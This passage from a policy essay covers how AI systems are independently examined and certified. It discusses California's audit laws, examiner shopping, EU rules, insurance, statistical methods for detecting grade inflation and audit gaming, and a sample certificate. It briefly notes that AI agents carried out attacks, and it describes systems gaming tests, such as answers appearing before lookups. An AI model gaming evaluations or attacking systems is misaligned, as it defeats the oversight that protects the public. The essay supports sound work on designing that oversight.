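Neither California law sets a pass mark. Both define a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Under an earlier draft of SB 813, the audit would have assessed whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the signed definition, an auditor can report that a company follows its testing procedures without determining whether its system succeeds on 85% or 95% of tasks. IVOs must also be able to assess the risks of a system in operation, but they propose their own benchmarks and methods when they apply to the agency.

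The legal protection a developer would get from a good result shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. In an early version, private bodies would have certified AI models, and a developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by proving that its model was certified at the time (an affirmative defence). A later version replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which would hold unless the injured person showed otherwise. The signed law provides only that an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

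The size of the reward affects who applies. Suppose a developer expects to pay $100 million in damages over the life of its customer-service system, and an application costs $5 million. A complete defence saves the full $100 million, so the weak system's 10% chance of passing is worth $10 million and its developer applies. If a presumption saves $40 million, that chance is worth only $4 million and the weak system's developer doesn't apply, but the strong system's developer still does. If the audit is merely relevant evidence and saves $5 million, even the strong system's developer expects to gain slightly less than the fee. In this example, the presumption separates the two systems best. In California, an audit's legal value alone may persuade few developers to seek one.

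SB 813 also makes the fact that an audit took place relevant, whatever its result, and doesn't say the auditor must be an IVO. An ordinary registered auditor that follows a recognised standard may therefore offer the same legal benefit as an IVO, which weakens the case for seeking IVO status. A critical audit could hurt the developer in court, so the developer still has a reason to prefer an auditor who writes mild reports.

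A developer can easily shop for a lenient auditor because neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires auditors to share bad results. It can commission a report, keep it private if it lists serious deficiencies, and hire someone else. SB 813 forbids payment terms that depend on the result, but the developer still decides who gets the next contract, as issuers do with credit rating agencies. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an investigator could reconstruct the history. The agency could prevent much of this shopping if it required auditors to notify it whenever they begin a covered audit, and told each new auditor about earlier ones.

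As signed, AB 1405 forbids individuals to seek or accept a job with the audited company only while they are taking part in the audit. An earlier draft barred an auditor from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Under the signed text, someone could finish a favourable report and start negotiating with the developer days later. The law is stricter about moves from the company to the auditor. An auditor may not assign anyone who, as the company's employee, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

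### What California may do next

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The agency now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for IVOs, eight months earlier than SB 813 requires. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) gives 1 December 2027 as the new deadline for the auditor registry. Mondaq gives the same date in its list of deadlines but 1 May in its main text. Unregistered auditors can keep working until January 2029.

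The order also asked the agency and a group of experts to consider placing an IVO permanently inside each frontier laboratory, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. An embedded IVO would get access more easily and could observe a model before the laboratory used it internally. But it might depend on that laboratory for most of its income, and concern for reputation deters leniency least when an examiner depends on one client. A regime that embeds examiners should therefore appoint them itself and rotate them.

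The resulting report, published in November, proposes that the state set baseline standards for AI companies and that independent examiners test models throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). IVOs would have to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency. The developer would no longer control who sees a bad result, but other IVOs would still depend on the regulator to share it with them.

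The report also recommends that the state license IVOs, revoke the licenses of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning evaluations to them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing the month before that evaluators face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. State assignment would remove most of that pressure, provided developers could not punish unwelcome examiners by slowing their access.

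How to pay examiners is less settled. The report proposes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, to fund a public computing service called CalCompute. A 10% surcharge would add $60,000 to a $600,000 audit and more to a more thorough one, which gives developers a slight incentive to choose less thorough audits. A levy on a developer's revenue could raise the same money without that incentive, and could also pay for the audits. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

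These recommendations bind no one until the legislature acts, and California has already dropped an audit requirement once. The original version of SB 53, the state's 2025 frontier AI law, required independent audits from 2030. Legislators removed the requirement in response to opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

### Connecticut, Illinois and Congress

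Connecticut passed an IVO law in the spring of 2026. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, describes a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court without fully shielding it. According to the essay, developers will probably select and pay the IVOs under this and similar schemes. Unless the five IVOs tell one another about refusals, a developer can try each in turn, which gave the weak system in the earlier example a 41% chance of passing.

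With only five IVOs, the department would also lose a fifth of the examiners if it withdrew one approval, perhaps in the middle of several assessments. The department could be strict more easily if it lined up a replacement in advance and kept the power to order a second examination of anything a removed IVO had certified.

Illinois law requires annual audits of the largest developers from 2028, which creates demand for examiners, while California has so far concentrated on increasing the supply. Illinois could draw on that supply by accepting auditors that California had vetted. If Illinois developers hire their own auditors, as audited companies usually do, they could replace a strict auditor each year. Appointing auditors for a fixed term of several years would prevent these yearly replacements.

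The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to retain licensed IVOs, which would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. Direct reporting is an improvement on California's signed laws, because a developer that changed IVO after a critical report could not hide the report from the government. But "retain" implies that the developer would still choose its IVO. The overseers would see which IVOs wrote mild reports, but over time the developers would too. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the IVO model.

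California's legislature passed SB 813 without its liability shield. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), a committee held the bill back in May 2025, but it returned the following January and passed both houses by wide margins on 30 August 2026. AI Frontiers' August essay wrongly says that the bill failed.

### The European rules on second opinions

Annex VII of the AI Act restricts examiner shopping. When a developer applies to a notified body, it must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with any other. It therefore cannot submit one system to several bodies and choose the most favorable result.

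If the body refuses a certificate, it has to give the developer detailed reasons. Article 45 also requires it to inform its national authority and the other notified bodies of the refusal, and of any later decision to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate. It has to share information about certificates it has issued only when another body asks. The body reports refusals only to officials and other examiners, so a narrow failure does not publicly embarrass the developer.

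Neither rule forbids a second body from passing a system that the first refused. The second body may have good reasons, such as a repaired fault, but it will know that it has to explain the difference if asked. Under Annex VII, if a system fails because of the data used to train it, the developer must retrain it before applying again. The Act therefore requires a real change before that kind of retake, but it sets no error budget and does not require a longer test.

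The declaration has two weak points. A developer might argue that an application for a slightly altered system is a different application, and could then truthfully sign. It might also withdraw its application when the assessment is going badly, before the body refuses anything. Article 45 requires bodies that assess the same types of system to share relevant information about negative results, but it is unclear whether an unfinished assessment counts. Adopting the medical examiners' practice of counting incomplete attempts would settle this.

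These safeguards apply to very few AI systems. Annex III lists eight areas of high-risk use, and the Annex VII procedure applies to only one of them, biometrics. Even in biometrics, developers may assess their own systems if they fully apply recognised European standards that cover the requirements. Developers also assess their own systems in the other seven areas, which include hiring, education and access to essential services. Products such as medical devices have their own procedures. The customer-service system in the running example would normally need no certificate.

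The Act also leaves general-purpose models outside the procedure, however capable they are. The European Commission's AI Office supervises them, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the most dangerous capabilities, Europe therefore relies on a public authority to select the examiner, rather than on a market of notified bodies. A public authority likewise takes the notified body's place in the exception for police and immigration systems. When harm would fall on people who did not choose the product, the Act tends not to let the developer choose the examiner.

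### When a developer can choose the jurisdiction

Differences between jurisdictions also let developers choose which rules apply to some of their work. A law that applies to every system sold in a state is hard to avoid by moving headquarters. A developer can leave a small market, but few would give up California or the EU. Training and internal use are easier to move. If one country requires an examination before staff may use a powerful model and another requires one only before sale, a developer can train the model and use it internally in the second country without an examination. Harm from a theft of the model or an internal accident there can easily spread to the first country.

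The choice becomes much more valuable under mutual recognition, where each jurisdiction accepts certificates issued in the others. Suppose three states each test customer-service systems on 100 fresh tasks, with pass marks of 90, 92 and 94.

| Rule | Weak system can sell in all three states | Strong system cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Each state requires its own certificate | 0.001% | 29% |
| Any certificate opens all three, and refusals stay hidden | 13% | 0.02% |
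| Any certificate opens all three, with one application in total | 10% | 1.1% |
| The same, with a common pass mark of 92 | 2.7% | 6.3% |

Separate certificates keep the weak system out but also exclude nearly three in ten strong systems from at least one state. Mutual recognition avoids those exclusions but lets the most lenient state set the standard for all three. The other two can keep their higher pass marks, but developers have little reason to take their tests. The lenient state may even benefit, since it collects the fees while people elsewhere bear much of the harm.

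Recognition therefore needs a common minimum standard and a shared record of refusals. The EU has both within its borders, at least for the few systems that notified bodies examine. A certificate from a body in one member state is valid in all of them, so each body needs to know about refusals by the others. The AI Act also lets examiners from outside the EU do this work under an international agreement, if they meet equivalent requirements.

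SB 813 contains a milder form of recognition. Where practicable, California's agency must let companies reuse audits they prepared for substantially similar requirements, if those audits also satisfy California's. Mondaq considers this a significant saving for companies that already have thorough audits by outside firms. The condition protects California's standard but doesn't cover audits the company chose not to submit. The agency should ask for a list of every examiner that has assessed the system for a similar purpose, including those whose reports the company would rather not submit.

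Countries have more to gain from recognising each other's findings that a model has a dangerous capability than findings that it lacks one. If an examiner in one country finds credible evidence that a model can break into well-defended networks, the model is no safer elsewhere, so other countries should restrict it too. They should defer less to a low score, because the examiner may have tried less hard. A treaty could make restrictions apply everywhere at once while leaving each country free to retest a cleared model.

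Critics of state laws say that fifty sets of standards would raise costs without making anyone safer. The table partly supports this complaint, since repeated tests exclude good systems by chance. Small developers would suffer most from duplicated fees. Newsom called for national rules when he signed the two bills, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

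In California's defense, SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where it can. Congress has also passed no national standard for states to depart from, and differing schemes may show which rules work. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that regulation in one jurisdiction prepares the way for others. In the same report, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology expected an international framework to be very hard to create before the United States had a domestic one. Variety in methods seems useful at this stage, but there is little benefit in states using different forms, definitions and record-keeping, and they could agree on those without waiting for Congress.

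### The case for licensed private examiners

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets" in AI. Governments would set target outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators but could choose which. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, compares his version, "private governance", to bank supervision. Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned it into model legislation and backed SB 813.

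The argument for private examiners is that officials understand frontier systems less well than the people who build them, and that detailed rules go out of date while a legislature is still debating them. A private examiner can hire specialists at market salaries and change its tests in a week. Competition rewards the examiner that finds a cheaper or more accurate way to reach the required outcome. The government then supervises a handful of examiners instead of every model.

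A licence can also deter leniency better than reputation can. In the earlier example, an 18% chance of exposure was too small to deter an examiner from giving a false pass to keep a $10 million client. If exposure costs the examiner its licence and $100 million in future income, the expected loss is $18 million, which exceeds the client's value. But leniency becomes profitable again if the government revokes the licence in fewer than about half of the cases it discovers, and a government that depends on very few examiners may well hesitate to revoke a licence.

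Measuring outcomes is the harder problem. An insurer can count the claims its software handled wrongly last year and compare systems certified by different examiners, but this doesn't work for disasters that have never happened. An examiner that reduces the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 will usually have the same record after five years as one that did nothing. The government then has to judge the examiner's methods, which requires much of the expertise that the market was supposed to make unnecessary.

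Regulatory markets therefore suit competence tests well, but dangerous-capability tests less well. A regime can also use private examiners without letting developers choose them. California's November report, on which Hadfield was one of the four outside experts who advised, suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to licensed IVOs. This would keep specialised private examiners and some competition over quality. Examiners would no longer face the pressure of losing customers to a better competitor, but customers in this market have mixed reasons for switching.

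### The case for public examiners

A public examiner does not depend on developers for business. It can demand access by law, combine its tests with classified information about likely attackers, and act on a bad result the same day. When it finds a weakness in one developer's model, it can immediately test the other developers' models for it. These advantages are largest in the safety-critical tests for which Stein and colleagues recommended direct public involvement.

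A California ballot initiative examined by the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) would have created an independent state commission with authority to regulate frontier AI companies. Independence from ministers or a governor matters because a public examiner can also favour some developers, and a developer refused by the only examiner can only turn to the courts.

The obvious difficulties for a public examiner are money and skilled staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate audit costs at least $1 million, so the federal testing centre's entire $10 million budget would pay for ten at most. Governments have also struggled to match AI companies' salaries. A levy on developers could solve the funding problem, but officials who expect to work for a developer later may be as reluctant to offend it as a contractor is. A public examiner therefore needs a waiting period before its staff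 can join companies they examined, and occasional re-examination by an outside party.

### The case for compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers' essay rejects the IVO model because the developer would hire its own examiner. It proposes that the law require liability insurance instead, so that the body assessing the risk has its own capital at stake. Like an IVO, an insurer gains clients by being lenient, but if it underestimates a client's risk, it charges too little and then has to pay the claims.

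Insurance works well for frequent, moderate harm, and it doesn't require an official to choose a pass mark. Suppose a weak customer-service system causes $20 million of claims a year and a strong one causes $5 million. An insurer that mistakes the weak system for the strong one loses about $15 million in the first year, so it has good reason to pay for a longer test, ask about private trial runs and choose an examiner that will report unwelcome results. The premium also gives the developer a reason to improve the system, since the strong one costs $15 million less a year to insure.

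Rare, very large losses undo much of this. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a careless one has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected harm is $100 million a year for the first and $1 billion for the second. If the law requires $1 billion of cover, the insurer expects to pay only $100,000 a year for the first and $1 million for the second.

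Telling the two developers apart is therefore worth $900 million a year to the public but at most $900,000 to the insurer, less than the price of a moderate audit. Requiring more cover helps only up to the limit of the insurer's own resources. An insurer with $20 billion of capital can't lose more than that, so it would still ignore 98% of the damage. Experience will not correct its judgment either, because an insurer that wrongly treats the careless developer as careful has a 98% chance of facing no claims in 20 years.

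Insurers also rely on accidents at different clients being largely independent. A flaw in one widely used model could produce claims from thousands of businesses in the same week. Insurers may exclude such events from their policies, and a certificate of insurance would then give regulators little information about the danger that most worries them. A claim also requires proof that the model caused the harm, which may be impossible to obtain after an anonymous attack.

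Several remedies exist, but each involves the government again. American nuclear operators buy private insurance up to a limit and contribute to a common pool if an accident costs more. AI developers in such a pool would have a reason to watch its most careless member, though they might also agree to keep standards low. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that reveal a risk of uninsurable ones. The developer would then pay some of the cost of that risk while it still could, but only if a smaller accident happened first.

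Insurance therefore looks like a good way to select the examiner for competence certificates, where losses appear quickly and insurers can pay them. For catastrophic risks, insurance can supplement a public decision about which models are too dangerous to release, but it is a poor substitute for that decision.

### Whether evaluation displaces regulation

An audit scheme can also take the place of a rule. Legislators who create one may feel that they have dealt with the problem, and companies can cite a favourable report to argue that stricter rules are unnecessary. Early drafts of SB 813, for example, included an affirmative defence that would have allowed a certificate to defeat an injured person's claim even if the examiner had missed the fault. The certificate would have replaced liability, which for now is one of the few binding constraints on developers.

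The scope of an evaluation can narrow the debate in the same way. California's November report covers only catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children. According to CalMatters, the report's co-authors reply that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk will make other harms easier to assess later.

California offers some support for the view that voluntary audits lead to stronger rules. Within ten weeks of signing a voluntary scheme, the governor was promoting compulsory standards and testing. But AI agents carried out a series of attacks that year, and those attacks may explain the change better than the audit laws do. A year earlier, SB 53 had moved in the opposite direction when it lost its audit requirement.

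Compulsory evaluation can still be superficial. Bauer-Kahan worries that companies will test their models for show, but believes strong legal requirements can prevent this. O'Shaughnessy warns that organisations assessed only because the law demands it tend to do the minimum, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes. Both can be right, because a legal duty stops a developer from refusing the test or burying the result, but cannot easily make the developer curious about what might go wrong.

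A legislature can reduce displacement by stating what follows from each result before testing starts. If a high score on a dangerous-capability test automatically brings restrictions, the evaluation triggers a binding rule, but if it leads only to a report, the developer still decides how to respond. The legislature can also provide that a pass leaves every other duty in force, and it can let courts examine the facts behind the certificate, as SB 813's signed text does.

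## Checking whether a regime is being gamed

A regime with sensible rules can still certify weak systems if examiners round up scores or developers find a way to pass that nobody foresaw. This often leaves traces in the regime's records. A regulator therefore needs a record of every score, attempt, withdrawal, refusal, change of examiner, re-examination and later failure, in a form that lets it compare examiners.

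### What each record can reveal

Nearly every suspicious pattern also has an innocent explanation, so the regulator needs a further check that separates the two.

| Record | What a suspicious pattern may mean | Innocent explanation | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores bunched just above the pass mark | Examiners turn near misses into passes | Developers stop improving a system once they expect it to pass | Have someone else regrade the near misses and narrow passes without seeing the first grades |
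| Pass rates by examiner | One examiner is lenient | It had stronger applicants | Assign applicants at random, or re-examine a sample from each examiner |
| Attempts and withdrawals | Developers withdraw when a test is going badly | The developer cancelled the product, or the harness broke | Compare scores at the point of withdrawal with those of other systems at the same stage |
| Moves to a new examiner after a refusal | Developers are looking for leniency | The first examiner was slow, or the system has improved | Look at the pass rate of systems that moved with the same digital fingerprint |
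| Disagreement on re-examination | The first examiner was careless or lenient | The tasks or harness differed | Run the original tasks again on both examiners' harnesses |
| Failures after certification | The test missed a weakness | The system has more users, or they ask for different things | Count failures per 1,000 requests, and run the certified version on fresh tasks of the original kind |

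On a dangerous-capability test, the scores to worry about are those just below the limit.

Chance variation in scores helps with the first row. Suppose many developers tune their systems to a true success rate of 91% and then apply. On 100 fresh tasks, these systems score 89 about four-fifths as often as they score 90, because developers can't control which tasks the examiner draws. If the register shows five times as many 90s as 89s, tuning can't be the reason. Either someone is changing grades or failed attempts are missing from the register.

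### Teachers who graded their own school's students

High-school students in New York must pass the Regents Examinations to graduate. Until 2012, teachers at the students' own schools graded the exams. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) studied 1.6 million of these exams, taken in New York City between 2004 and 2010. It used only first attempts, because retakes can cause scores to bunch even without manipulation.

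The examinations had important cutoffs at 55 and 65 points out of 100. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of students at each score, excluding scores near a cutoff, and used it to estimate how many students would have received those excluded scores without interference. Fewer students than estimated scored just below the cutoffs, and more scored at or just above them, by a similar number. Teachers had apparently inflated the scores on about 6% of all the examinations, and on about 44% of those close enough to a cutoff for a small change to matter.

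A certifier with several hundred first attempts could do the same. If the curve predicts 20 systems scoring 88 or 89 but the register lists only eight, and 12 more systems than predicted score 90 or 91, then about 60% of the near misses seem to have become passes.

Dee and colleagues also tested innocent explanations for the jumps. The scores of younger students in the city, whose tests the state graded centrally, showed no jumps, which suggests that high-stakes tests don't produce them on their own. The rules required teachers to regrade mathematics and science papers that scored 60 to 64, but the jumps probably didn't come only from correcting mistakes. Almost all the extra scores in those subjects were exactly 55 or 65, and honest corrections would not stop so neatly at the cutoff.

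In May 2011 the state banned regrading of papers that scored just below the cutoffs. In 2012 some schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools graded the papers at central sites, and a year later all schools used this system. The table shows the share of scores near the 65-point cutoff that teachers inflated in each June's examinations.

| June | Schools that joined the pilot | Other schools |
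|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, after the ban on regrading | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, with central grading in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, with central grading everywhere | About zero | About zero |

The 2012 comparison is good evidence that the choice of grader matters, because the ban applied to both groups. It doesn't show that central grading would have worked without the ban.

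Money does not seem to have been the motive. In an experiment that paid some schools bonuses based partly on Regents results, teachers in those schools inflated 41% of the scores near a cutoff, compared with 44% in schools without bonuses. Dee and colleagues think teachers mostly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. After months of working with a developer's staff, an AI examiner may also want to spare them a narrow failure, even if a central pool pays the examiner a flat fee, as in Gujarat. Graders should therefore not know whose system they are grading or how many more successes it needs to pass. If the regime rechecks scores just below the pass mark, it should also recheck those just above.

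Software grading would help but might not solve the problem. One Regents chemistry examination had only multiple-choice questions, and the number of students at each score still jumped at the cutoffs, though less than on similar examinations with written answers.

The state had the evidence long before it acted. After The Wall Street Journal published an analysis of the scores in February 2011, an education official acknowledged that the department had known about the anomalies for some time. A regime should publish its score distributions every year so that outsiders can look for jumps too.

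### Combining two warning signs

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) looked for Chicago teachers who gave out test answers or changed the ones students wrote. They had every answer that students in more than 40,000 classes in grades 3 to 7 gave on a multiple-choice test between 1993 and 2000.

Jacob and Levitt looked for two signs of cheating. One was a large rise in a class's scores followed by an unusually small rise, or a fall, the next year. The other was strange answers, such as a block of identical answers from many students, or students getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Either sign can have an innocent cause, since a gifted teacher also raises scores, and a class that has spent months on fractions will give similar answers about them. The two signs were almost unrelated in most classes, but the share of classes with unusual score changes rose steeply among those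 with the strangest answers. From that excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4% to 5% of classes each year.

The method was tested on real answer sheets that had been altered. When three consecutive answers were corrected for a quarter of a class, the method detected the change only 4% of the time. With six answers corrected for half the class, it detected just under 60% of cases. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated good teachers who achieved the same gains honestly. A flag from such a method deserves attention, but the absence of flags is only weak evidence that there was no mild cheating.

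In 2002 the school system let them retest over 100 classes a few weeks after the official test, under conditions that prevented cheating. They chose some classes because they suspected cheating, some because their scores had risen sharply without strange answers, and some at random. The table gives the average rise in scores since the previous year, on a scale where a typical class gained about 14 points in reading.

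| Group | Rise on the official test | Rise on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected cheating, reading | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but ordinary answers, reading | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random, reading and mathematics | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The randomly chosen classes show how far scores fall on a retest when there is no particular reason to suspect cheating. A certifier that retested only suspicious systems could mistake an ordinary fall for proof of cheating.

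For an AI system, one sign of gaming could be an official score far above its score on fresh tasks. Another could be logs in which the right answer appears before the system has looked up the order. Both together are much stronger evidence than either alone, and retesting the frozen system alongside a few randomly chosen ones would help settle whether gaming occurred.

Chicago also raised the stakes of its test in 1996, and cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in others. When a certificate becomes more valuable, the regulator should add checks first for systems close to the pass mark.

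### What second inspections found in American hospitals

A hospital can qualify for payment under Medicare, America's public health insurance for older people, by passing an inspection by an approved private examiner. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) then sends state inspectors to a sample of these hospitals within 60 days, without telling the inspectors what the private examiner found. According to CMS's *FY 2022 Report to Congress (RTC)* (2025), state inspectors visited 99 hospitals in the 2019 fiscal year and found serious deficiencies in 48, including 42 where the private examiner had missed at least one.

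In the same period CMS also scored the examiners on tasks such as sending letters on time and keeping accurate schedules, and their average scores were mostly above 90%. It retired those measures in 2020 because the scores were consistently high, and recognised that year that they were administrative and did not assess the quality of inspections. A regulator looking only at those scores would have thought the system was working well.

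Refusal rates can also mislead, because they depend partly on how many of an examiner's inspections are first inspections. An examiner must refuse a hospital if its first inspection there finds a serious deficiency. In the 2021 fiscal year the examiner DNV refused 13 hospitals in 167 inspections, while the Joint Commission, the largest examiner, refused four in 913. DNV's refusal rate was about 18 times as high, but first inspections made up a quarter of its work and under 4% of the Joint Commission's. If every refusal followed a first inspection, the refusal rates for first inspections would be 31% for DNV and 11% for the Joint Commission. DNV also did no better when state inspectors checked its work in 2019 and early 2020. It had missed serious deficiencies in nine of 16 hospitals, compared with 47 of 114 for the Joint Commission, though 16 is too few for a firm comparison.

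CMS warns that a high disagreement rate does not necessarily mean the examiner did poor work. CMS assumes that any serious deficiency found later was already there at the first inspection, and it counts an inspection as a miss if the examiner overlooked even one. In 2020 this method produced a 100% disagreement rate for psychiatric hospitals, based on five inspections, although the examiner had found some of the same problems at all five.

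A frozen AI system doesn't change between two examinations, but the examiners' software may differ. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, reviewed their own audits of five safety benchmarks on two models and showed that hidden details of the software can produce an audit's conclusion. None of their results met the standard they had set for confirmation. Two examiners who disagree should therefore exchange code and logs before the regulator blames either.

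Agreement between examiners can also mislead if both use similar AI models to grade answers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites a finding that nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent votes. People should grade at least a sample of the second examiner's tasks.

CMS has also tried sending observers to watch the private examiners' inspectors instead of repeating the inspection. This avoids the problem of changes between visits, but inspectors who know someone is watching will probably take more care. In the Federal Register (2024), CMS proposed to use disagreement rates as performance measures and to require examiners with unacceptable scores to submit a correction plan, which CMS could publish. An AI regime should have a similar rule, because examiners have little reason to improve if bad results have no consequences.

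### How many certificates to re-examine

Suppose 10% of the certificates in a large pool are false and re-examination always detects a false one. A regulator that re-examines 29 certificates at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one, since the chance of finding none is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%. If only 2% are false, the regulator needs to re-examine 149 for the same chance.

The regulator needs a larger sample if re-examination misses some false certificates. Suppose 10% of certificates are false and the second examiner detects only 60% of those. Each random check then has a 6% chance of finding a false certificate. A sample of 29 has an 83% chance of finding at least one, compared with 95% if re-examination were perfect, and the regulator needs a sample of 49 to restore the 95% chance.

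A sample of 29 certificates is enough to signal a problem but too small to show precisely how common false certificates are. If three of the 29 are false, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. If none are false, it could still be almost 10%. The regulator also has to choose the sample at random, because developers and examiners will take more care with certificates they expect it to check.

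### When one examiner passes more applicants

Suppose one examiner passes 45 of 50 applicants and another passes 30 of 50. If both had the same underlying pass rate, luck would produce a gap this large only about once in 1,000 comparisons. But the gap could still be innocent if the first examiner had stronger applicants. On the 100-task test from the running example, two equally strict examiners would be expected to produce these results if the first had 45 strong applicants and five weak ones, and the second had 28 strong and 22 weak.

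Retesting the systems that the first examiner certified can show which explanation is right. If the first examiner had 45 strong applicants, probably no more than one or two of its certificates are false. If its applicants were like the second examiner's, at least 17 of its 45 certificates must be false, and a longer test on fresh tasks would expose nearly all of them. The regulator should also retest some systems that the second examiner refused, in case that examiner is too strict.

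Comparing many examiners can also produce false alarms. Twenty examiners form 190 pairs, so a regulator should expect luck alone to produce one or two gaps large enough to have only a 1% chance of appearing in any given pair.

### When there are only a dozen developers

These methods need many certificates, but a frontier regime may have only 12. If one of the 12 is false, a random sample of three has a 75% chance of missing it, and even a sample of 11 has an 8% chance. Twelve scores are also too few to show bunching. If one examiner passes four of four developers and another passes two of four, luck could easily explain the gap.

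The regulator therefore has to re-examine every certificate by looking for evidence among its hundreds of graded tasks. Suppose a system succeeded on 340 of 400 tasks, and the examiner recorded 20 of its failures as successes to get it to the pass mark of 360. If a second examiner regrades 50 of the recorded successes at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. A single wrong grade may be an honest mistake, so the second examiner should regrade the recorded failures too. If the first examiner favoured the developer, its mistakes will mostly be failures recorded as successes, whereas a careless examiner will also have recorded successes as failures.

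Repeated checks over the life of the certificate add evidence, but only if the developer can't predict them. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) simulated a company that reported a figure in each of 12 rounds, four of which the auditor checked. The company overstated the figure by five percentage points except in rounds when it knew the auditor would check. When it knew all four of those rounds in advance, it was never caught. When the auditor kept them secret, it caught the company in all 30 simulations, after an average of 1.3 unchecked rounds.

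The company could also hide the overstatement by basing its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000. That widened the margin of error from about three points to ten, so a five-point gap fell within it. A rule that flagged any report based on fewer than 500 cases caught this at the first check, but it would also flag an honest company with few cases. Burnat and Davidson stress that the simulation does not measure how often real companies do these things.

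Frequent checks also produce false alarms, so the regulator should treat a first flag only as a reason for a longer test.

### A complete certificate

The hypothetical certificate below is for a customer-service system in a market large enough to produce hundreds of certificates a year.

| Entry | Number or rule |
|---|---|
| Object | Refund Assistant 4.2 as sold, with a digital fingerprint of its weights and a record of its instructions, tools, filters and reasoning effort. The certificate permits its sale for answering written customer requests in English. |
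| Pass mark | 360 successes in 400 tasks. This system had 379. |
| Test version | Version 7, with 40 fresh tasks on each of ten kinds of request. The system has access to the order database, one try and at most 30 steps per task. A wrong or rude reply is a failure. |
| Date | The 20-business-day test period began with the complete submission on 1 February 2027. The examiner issued the certificate on 1 March. |
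| Retakes | At most three in 12 months, across all versions of the product, each with 400 fresh tasks. A changed version needs 360 successes. An unchanged one needs 90% of all its tasks so far, such as 720 of 800. This was the first attempt. |
| Feedback | The examiner retires the tasks for every developer after each attempt and then releases the full record. Developers can use a separate set of 1,000 diagnostic tasks at any time. |
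| Examiner | The regulator draws one of eight approved examiners at random for a three-year term. The developer pays $5 million per attempt into a central fund, which pays the examiner a flat fee. |
| Expiry | 1 August 2027, or earlier if the weights change or the success rate falls more than two points below the last full test. The examiner runs 100 fresh tasks on a secret date each month, and 400 more if the score is below 90. |
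| Re-examination | A second examiner regrades 50 recorded successes and all the failures for every certificate. It also retests 29 certificates a year, drawn at random, on 400 fresh tasks each. |

With 400 tasks in every attempt, the pass mark can stay at 90%, and the $5 million fee is enough to deter the weak system's developer. A system with a true success rate of 89% would still pass fairly often, but this is acceptable because a one-point shortfall does little harm in customer service. The five-month term is based on the earlier assumption that 2% of systems stop qualifying each month, and the regulator should change the term if retests show a different rate.

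For a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, the fingerprint and the central fund can stay, but most other entries change. The object becomes the model with its safeguards off, and the filters need their own test if release depends on them. The pass mark becomes no credible successes in 300 tries, which limits the success rate to about 1% at 95% confidence. The examiner uses several strong test versions, with the tools and budget of a plausible attacker, and counts the highest credible result. It tests before internal use and again before release, with at least 20 business days each time.

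A retake can't cancel a credible success, and the examiner can test again whenever someone finds a better way to draw out the ability. The feedback describes the ability but not the tasks that revealed it. A public body appoints the examiner and pays for its elicitation time. Clearance also ends if the developer gives the model a larger computing budget or a tool for acting on other computers. A second examiner uses different methods to re-examine every cleared model, and a credible success by either examiner leads to restrictions.
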